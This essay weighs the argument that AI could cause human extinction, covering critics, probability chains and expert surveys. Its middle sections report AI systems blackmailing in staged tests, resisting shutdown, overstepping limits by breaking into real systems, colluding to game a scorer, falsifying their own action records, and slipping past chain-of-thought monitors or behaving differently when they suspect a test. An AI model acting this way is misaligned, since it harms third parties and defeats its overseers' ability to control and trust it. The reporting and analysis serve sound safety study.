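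Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over its own development gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, since even the fastest exponential curve is continuous. But it argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but dangerously steep.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. He adds that if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972. This is a good answer to people who treat computing power as a measure of intelligence. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player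 rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above can expect 99%. The extinction argument is about who would win, and a steady rise in one player's rating soon makes an even match hopeless for the other.

Thorstad also holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he shows that some defenders of the intelligence explosion fall well short of that standard. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important, to support the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that this is one data point, from a time when easy discoveries remained. His standard is fair for the claim that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent within months. It is less clearly fair for the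 claim that AI will eventually be able to defeat humanity, which is all the argument requires.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters much less than both sides assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but then missed two-thirds of real cases. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

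They also distinguish between trying a technology and depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, even if others are careful. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it. In its forecast, the adopters that matter most are governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and are better than anyone at using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay, although the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025.

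Both sides could be right about their own examples, since hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt AI that its developers adopt in a week. If so, slow adoption is a good objection to the gradual route to extinction but a weaker one to the sudden route. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. But Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so developers can cause harm before a product reaches any customer.

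They also doubt that intelligence could achieve as much as people fear. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chess rewards calculation, but elections depend partly on chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason they should lie at the human level. Someone in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters have since done better.

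In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misses their point. They don't think human ability is fixed by biology, because people keep improving by mastering new tools, including AI. They therefore think the fair comparison is between an AI working alone and trained people who use the best tools available.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't refute the exact prediction, because giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests. But it counts against the broader idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasiveness.

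Physical experiments may be a firmer limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that make discoveries by testing one idea after another. An agent with intelligence β, a number from 0 to 1, picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas would work, the chance that a test succeeds is

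β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten works, an agent with an intelligence level of β = 0.1 succeeds in 19% of its tests. A perfect agent succeeds every time, so it makes discoveries about five times as fast. This advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it cannot exceed the ratio of the two intelligence levels, which here is ten. In the simulations, a test in the physical world took 100 times as long as one on a computer. With physical tests, even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 with computer tests.

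The limit follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence improves only the choice of what to test. A better researcher may also design an experiment that answers several questions at once, or learn more from each result. The AI Futures Project makes this point about self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came mainly from how little the software learned from each mile. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker for work done entirely on computers, which would include hacking and much of AI research.

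Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first aligning it. Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use and limit its access to what its task requires. In their newsletter they write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable while AI remains close to human ability, but doubts that they would contain a superintelligence. A good password stops an ordinary criminal, but an organisation targeted by a hostile intelligence agency must also make sure that its own staff are loyal.

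The flaws that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet in September 2026 show that control is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, even for a company with every reason to get it right. But OpenAI found some of the flaws by looking for them, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view some support. Luuk's simulations also suggest that simple obstacles are worth having. When agents working on computers had to wait for authorisation at certain steps, a superintelligent agent's advantage over a regular one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

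### What would count against the argument?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the prediction of catastrophe is unscientific because it can't be tested, and he asks what would falsify it.

He is right about the conclusion, because nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Nobody can safely test the claim that it would be harmless either, so his objection doesn't support that claim. But several of the premises lead to predictions that people can check in advance.

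| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research | AI does nearly all the research and progress stays at its old pace |
| Intelligence brings power | AI clearly beats well-equipped human teams at forecasting and negotiation | It stays level with them despite far more computing power |
| Training produces unintended goals | Misbehaviour persists or grows in stronger models | It disappears, even when models have no sign that anyone is watching |
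| Control fails without alignment | Stronger models get past monitoring more often | Monitoring keeps up as both improve |

If misbehaviour in tests is evidence that a model is dangerous, good behaviour must be evidence that it is not. Yudkowsky himself explained this rule of probability in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), but some people who believe the argument are tempted to treat every result as support, reading misbehaviour as misalignment and good behaviour as a sign that the model is hiding something. A reader might think there is a 20% chance that a training method is dangerous, and expect misbehaviour in tests with a probability of 80% if it is dangerous and 40% if it is not. Seeing misbehaviour would raise the 20% to 33%, so seeing none would have to lower it, in this case to about 8%. If good behaviour were equally likely whether or not the method was dangerous, it would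 not be evidence for either.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compared the argument with the evidence available in November 2025. It concluded that researchers had observed none of the three things the argument requires: sustained self-improvement, AI that forms its own strategies, and lethal misalignment that nobody can correct.

A year later, his claim about self-improvement is still strictly true, since nobody has shown an AI repeatedly improving itself without people. But he also wrote that human teams had conceived every major advance, and quoted a review's claim that people control the process "at every stage". Those claims are harder to defend now that Claude leads about a quarter of the work at one of the largest developers.

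Later events have weakened his claim about strategy the most. It is debatable how much strategic awareness the Hugging Face attack took, but "none observed" is no longer a safe summary. His claim about lethal misalignment still holds, since nobody has documented an AI killing people in pursuit of its own goals. He also wrote that standard techniques were reducing catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude every year. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques.

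El Louadi's two charts prove less than he thinks. The first shows steady progress with no sudden acceleration, which he presents as evidence that AI is not improving itself. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that predicts how far a model's errors fall as computing power grows, so no acceleration from self-improvement could have appeared in it. The second shows research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. By 2025 the best models were close to the maximum score, so they had few points left to gain. On Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities, the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. New training methods devised by people could explain the faster growth, so it isn't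 evidence of self-improvement either.

He also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. It should, but only slightly, because for most of that time no machine could do any AI research. Believers and sceptics alike would have expected no explosion then, so only the last few years can provide evidence for one view over the other.

### Multiplying the premises

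Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, made the best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of the premises together. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the argument into six premises about what happens by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
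| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

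If every premise is given a probability of 50%, the product is about 2%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% each it is 53%. Two people who would both call every step "quite likely" could therefore differ by a factor of two. Carlsmith did not need to change his mind dramatically to double his own estimate. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, from 65% to 75% or from 40% to 46%, is enough.

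A reader who now feels certain of the first two premises, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make them true, gets about 10% from the same calculation while keeping Carlsmith's views on alignment. To get a much higher figure, the reader has to think that alignment is harder than Carlsmith did, or that misaligned systems would win more often, and faster chips and better test scores are weak evidence about either.

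Yudkowsky's complaint that such chains leave out other routes to the same outcome applies here. Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers the risk from AI that seeks power, but not from people who use AI to build weapons or from a society that gradually stops needing its citizens. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%. If the same failure would open all three, the chance would be closer to 5%.

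Luuk's account of a sudden catastrophe has six conditions, but an AI could meet some of them in different ways. It might find an existing dangerous system protected by a weak authorisation step, work entirely on computers, or have to invent something physical. Slow experiments block only the last route.

Nate Soares takes the reply further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argues that survival, rather than extinction, depends on a chain of conditions: researchers must solve alignment, developers must use the solution properly, and the world must be in a state where that is enough. If survival required six such conditions and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 26%. The same method can therefore support optimism or alarm, depending on which outcome is broken into steps. A reader can guard against this by writing out both chains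 and checking that the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Spoken arguments make this harder because people leave steps out. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast interviews relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. That doesn't make them less probable, since an extra premise may be an additional reason for the conclusion rather than another condition that must hold.

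### Is a 1% chance enough?

Some people think the exact result hardly matters, because governments should take precautions if AI has even a 1% chance of killing everyone. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, so a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save eight million lives on average.

The AI Futures Project supports this way of thinking with the example of Covid. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the spread of the virus and expected a pandemic. The other thought very bad scenarios were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The second camp was wrong, and the Project thinks that camp mistakenly treated an uncertain danger as if it were certainly absent. The Project admits that other alarms were false, such as the fear of Halley's Comet in 1910.

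The usual objection is that the argument would justify too much. Anybody can describe a catastrophe and claim a 1% chance of it, and a government that accepted such claims would have to act on whichever one described the worst catastrophe. The same argument can also be made against slowing AI down, since there may be a 1% chance that doing so in one country lets a dictatorship build superintelligence first.

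Supporters can answer that most imagined catastrophes don't deserve a probability as high as 1%. Superintelligence breaks no known law of physics, some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and several of the field's leading scientists think it could be lethal. These facts make it more worth investigating than an invented threat, but they don't establish that the chance is 1%. If the true chance were one in a million, the measure that seemed to save eight million lives would save 800.

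Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this standard to the dangers they take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, which nobody can model precisely either. That criticism is fair, but restricting everyone requires a better justification than funding research does.

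Whether a 1% chance justifies a precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project both support transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, which impose so little burden that they would be worthwhile even if the risk were much lower. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sets out the drawbacks of drastic measures and recommends investing in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may later have to take drastic measures anyway.

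The case for a worldwide halt, by contrast, depends on how high the risk of extinction is. Suppose a ten-year halt would remove half the risk, but would delay medical advances that could have saved a million lives a year, or ten million in total. The halt would save 40 million lives on average if the risk is 1%, but only four million if it is 0.1%. With these invented numbers, it would prevent more deaths than it causes only if the risk is above 0.25%, so anyone who supports a halt on these grounds has to show that the risk is at least that high.

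## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

The case for halting AI development rather than taking milder precautions depends partly on how well developers can give AI the goals they intend, and today's models provide some evidence. Since 2025, models have blackmailed a fictional executive, blocked their own shutdown and broken into other organisations' computers. Five questions help readers judge reports of such behaviour.

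- Was the setting real or staged? Researchers can repeat and vary a staged test, but a model may notice the staging and behave differently.
- Did anyone ask for the behaviour? A model that cheats on request is following instructions.
- How often did it happen, and out of how many chances? One case in ten runs and one in a million can produce the same headline.
- What was the model trying to achieve? Breaking into a computer to pass a test is different from breaking in to escape.
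- Who checked? Developers hold most of the records and have an interest in how an incident looks.

A model's motive is the hardest of these to establish. The main evidence is the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts, which can be incomplete or misleading. Experiments that change only one feature of the situation are a useful check on these notes. When people write that a model "wanted" something, they can only be describing what it wrote and did.

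### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

Anthropic published the best-known blackmail test in June 2025. It put each of 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one version, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

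Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, but the designers gave them a motive, a secret they could use and few other ways to respond. As a control, Anthropic removed the threat of replacement and gave the models no particular goal. None of them used blackmail, so the pressure in the scenario caused the behaviour. The test can't show how often a model in a real office would face the same pressure, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in actual use.

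Critics called this role-play. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, and an inbox containing an affair, a deadline and a computer about to be shut down reads like a thriller, so a model may just continue the story. Anthropic tested one version of this objection by having Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it decided it was in a test. A model that was playing a role should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was in a test. But Anthropic grouped the runs by the model's own judgment, so some other difference between them could have influenced both the judgment and the blackmail. The objection also matters less once a model controls a real inbox, because its threats would reach a real person even if it was only continuing a story.

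Palisade Research, which later filmed the interviews with AI employees, tested resistance to shutdown in 2025. It gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, that number fell to 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the remaining resistance came from conflicting instructions, since the models also had orders to finish the problems. When they told o3 and the other models they tested that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

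Palisade then tested more models and wordings. Some models interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, in 97% of runs in one arrangement, and small changes in wording made a large difference. A fixed will to survive should not depend so much on phrasing. But this sensitivity also makes a reassuring result with one wording weak evidence of how a model will behave with another.

These models are now far behind the best ones. The accidents of 2026 are more informative, because they involved stronger models and nobody staged the harm.

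### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, and gained access to private database records and private code. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

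Nobody asked the agents to carry out the attack, and they were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But the test made cheating more likely. An estimated 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the prescribed way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these targets. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had trained agents to work together in certain cases, so some may have treated each other's messages as instructions.

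The share of agents that attacked depends on which agents one counts. If there were 20,000 in all, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack joined in. The overall share was probably low mainly because most agents never found the board.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, such as Fortune's in July (2026), said the agents were looking in Hugging Face's data sets for answers that would let them pass. But within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They had also read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not read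 the records, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives often overlapped.

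None of this looks like an attempt by the agents to free themselves. Some even ran experiments to help the others that were likely to end their own run or make them fail their task. One with a large remaining budget reasoned that its own prospects were already close to nothing and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This is evidence against a survival instinct. But 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in obtaining passwords or shared computing resources, and some joined in hoping to find something useful without knowing what. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since access to more systems helps with almost any task.

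The agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and some questioned whether they were ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a data set's owner from a hacked system because it would mean manipulating a real person. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

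At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the scorer rather than people. This is less sinister, but people would have to rely on the same records to find out what an agent had done.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, and it gave them more than a thousand unredacted records. But most of the records seem to have had small gaps, the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading,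 so their account may be too charitable. The agreed scope excluded two important questions, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR has called for independent investigations that cover both, and acknowledges that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI accepted part of the blame. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In its defence, OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public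 products would have detected the attack.

### The break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

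All four incidents happened in exercises in which Anthropic told Claude to break into a machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic also told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the public registry removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

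In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind in September and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The change followed some of the best controlled experiments on any real incident. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic also showed single pieces of the evidence, without the history of the run, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that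 the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and that it was reckless about harm in the narrow pursuit of its task.

In July, Anthropic pointed out that its most recent model was the one that stopped by itself. When Anthropic later used the same method to rerun that model from points in the record, it usually went on attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

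Anthropic found no evidence that the models had coordinated, tried to evade oversight or pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise. This is the company's own assessment, though it has published the Mythos 5 record and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its own new monitors, which reads a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

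### The British runs

Mythos 5 misbehaved much more often in a similar exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as was then its normal practice, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

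This rate is about 5,000 times the one from Anthropic's first search, but the two measure different things. Anthropic counted runs of many models on many exercises, while AISI's 43 runs all gave Mythos 5, an unusually aggressive model, an open connection. Anthropic's rate is the better measure of how often its testing went badly wrong. AISI's is a better guide to what Mythos 5 does when it can reach real systems, although 43 runs of one exercise can give only a rough figure.

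AISI does not sell AI, and it published its findings on August 4, so this evidence depends less on a developer's word than the evidence from the other incidents. But AISI had its own decision to defend, because it had left the connection open.

### Engineering faults or unchosen goals?

Andrew Ng thinks people are making too much of all this. Speaking about what happened at Hugging Face, he told the New Delhi conference that "these are engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit. He compared AI to aviation, where nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly but engineers have made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He thinks AI developers are in the middle of the same process.

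There is a lot to support this. Impossible tasks, a connection left open by mistake and ignored warnings are ordinary faults that can be fixed in ordinary ways. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet.

Many safety researchers think such repairs leave the cause in place. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, called the attack "a major warning shot" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one people get. On this view, training had produced agents that pursued a passing score by means their developers had forbidden, and stronger barriers would not change what they pursued. Hinton, whose worry goes further, said in September that AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even if nobody used it maliciously.

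A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation: the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is close to what the LessWrong argument predicts. The cube-maker in that argument also does nothing except try very hard to complete its task.

Ng and the safety researchers can agree on nearly every fact about July. They differ over what will happen with stronger models.

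| | If these are engineering faults | If training produces unchosen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that developers already test for | Become rarer | Also become rarer, at least in tests |
| Situations nobody has tested | Repairs mostly carry over | Similar misconduct returns in new forms |
| Monitoring | Improves faster than models learn to get round it | Falls behind as models become more capable |
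| Serious accidents | Become smaller and less frequent | Become larger, even if less frequent |

Both readings predict better scores on known tests, so better scores can't settle the dispute. Unexpected behaviour is more informative. If Ng is right, incidents like July's should become rare over the next few generations of models, even in settings nobody prepared for. The September incident, in which an OpenAI model slipped onto the internet, counts somewhat against him because it followed two months of repairs, though it did far less harm than July's.

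The comparison with aviation has two weaknesses. First, a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which an aeroplane cannot do. Second, people can investigate even the worst plane crash, usually with legal powers that do not depend on the manufacturer's permission. No one would be left to investigate human extinction, and those who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to agree their terms with OpenAI.

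### Are newer models better behaved?

Anthropic's recent tests are the best evidence for Ng's side. The company recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran newer models through it. It also ran two series of tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents work, to see whether models would use resources placed outside them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results of one series. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) covers the other, called Siren.

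| Model | Severely harmful act in the rebuilt incident | Used outside files or passwords, first series | Misused outside resources, Siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 80% | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 21% | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | No figure | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | No figure | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

These are large improvements within months, and Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so misbehaviour does not have to grow with ability. Restraint in the first series is more impressive because most of its tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. In Siren, stating the rules clearly also reduced attempts to go beyond them, much as clear priorities had reduced resistance to shutdown.

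Anthropic found that models trained on more exercises designed to teach good conduct showed less biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. This is better evidence about the cause than a falling trend, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the effect. The exercises seem to help, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the bias in Mythos 5.

The main doubt is whether the newest models behave better or are only better at recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that the output of Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, mentioned suspicion of a test more often than that of any other recent Claude model. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training and how much from awareness of tests.

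Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model misuses outside resources 40% of the time when it thinks its situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of scenarios, its measured rate will be

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.95%

This score is close to what Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2, but the model in the example would be as dangerous outside the laboratory as Mythos 5 was inside it. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time everywhere would get nearly the same score.

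But suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. In the blackmail test, suspicion was associated with restraint. In the rebuilt Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, as though that made the actions acceptable. Test scores could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. To find out which, researchers would need to compare tests with records of ordinary use, or build tests that models can't distinguish from real work.

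Outside reviewers have given limited reassurance. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though it found some of the supporting claims weak. Neither METR nor Anthropic then knew that an early version of the same model had broken into real systems in January. The break-in was far from catastrophic, so it does not refute METR's judgement, but it shows that reviewers can miss what the developer has not yet found. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

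### Which premises this evidence affects

The evidence is most relevant to the premise that training does not determine an AI's goals. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted models that would solve an exercise within its rules, but some models pursued the result and ignored the rules. ABC7 reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August, so the problem is not limited to one company's methods. These cases support the weaker version of the premise, that present training methods sometimes fail and tests miss some of the failures. They do not support the claim that these methods almost never work, which Anthropic's recent results make harder to believe.

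The behaviour of current models partly supports the premise about power. Models sought access and passwords because these were useful, although nobody had built in a drive to dominate, which counts against LeCun's argument that machines would need such a drive. But the models sought them to complete a single exercise, and as far as the investigators could tell, none tried to keep its access for a later purpose of its own. A goal that ends with the exercise gives a model little reason to take over anything larger.

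The incidents so far support Christiano over Yudkowsky on whether humanity gets only one attempt. Dangerous behaviour appeared in systems too weak to do irreparable harm, so researchers could study and reduce it. Yudkowsky would answer that the fixes may fail in a stronger system, and the events of 2026 could not rule that out.

The incidents provide almost no evidence on three other premises: that people can build superintelligence, that it would defeat humanity, and that its goals would leave no place for people. The closest evidence on the third comes from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many could describe what was wrong with the attack, so they had learned something of human ethics, and in a few cases this changed what they did. Christiano hopes that an AI might spare people out of slight concern for them, but this requires the concern to hold when it conflicts with a goal. At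 Hugging Face it usually did not hold, although acting on it would have meant giving up only a better score.

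## How risk estimates compare across groups

The incidents of 2026 left several premises of the extinction argument open, so people who know the field still have to rely on judgement. Several organisations have asked them for a probability, and the median answers published in 2026 range from 2% to 25%. Much of this spread comes from how the questions were worded and who chose to answer.

The largest survey is by AI Impacts, which has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. It now writes to every author it can reach from six leading AI conferences and journals, according to its *FAQ*. It gathered its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

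The other current figures come from smaller groups. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, let the organisers publish their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel of AI experts between May 19 and June 10. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published in November.

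| Group | Date of answers | Sample | Outcome | Time span | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (history) | June–October 2022 | 89 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | By 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (history) | June–October 2022 | Some of its 80 experts | Same | By 2100 | 3% | – |
| Published AI researchers (history) | October 2023 | 1,321 | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | 5% | 16.2% |
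| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Some of 1,580 | Same wording as in 2023 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI experts | Same | By 2100 | 10% | – |
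| Nordic researchers and experts | November 2026 | 50 | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control | Before 2050 | – | – |

The rows marked as history contain answers from 2022 and 2023, when the best models were much weaker. Researchers gave the December 2024 answers about a year and a half before the Hugging Face attack, so those are not recent either.

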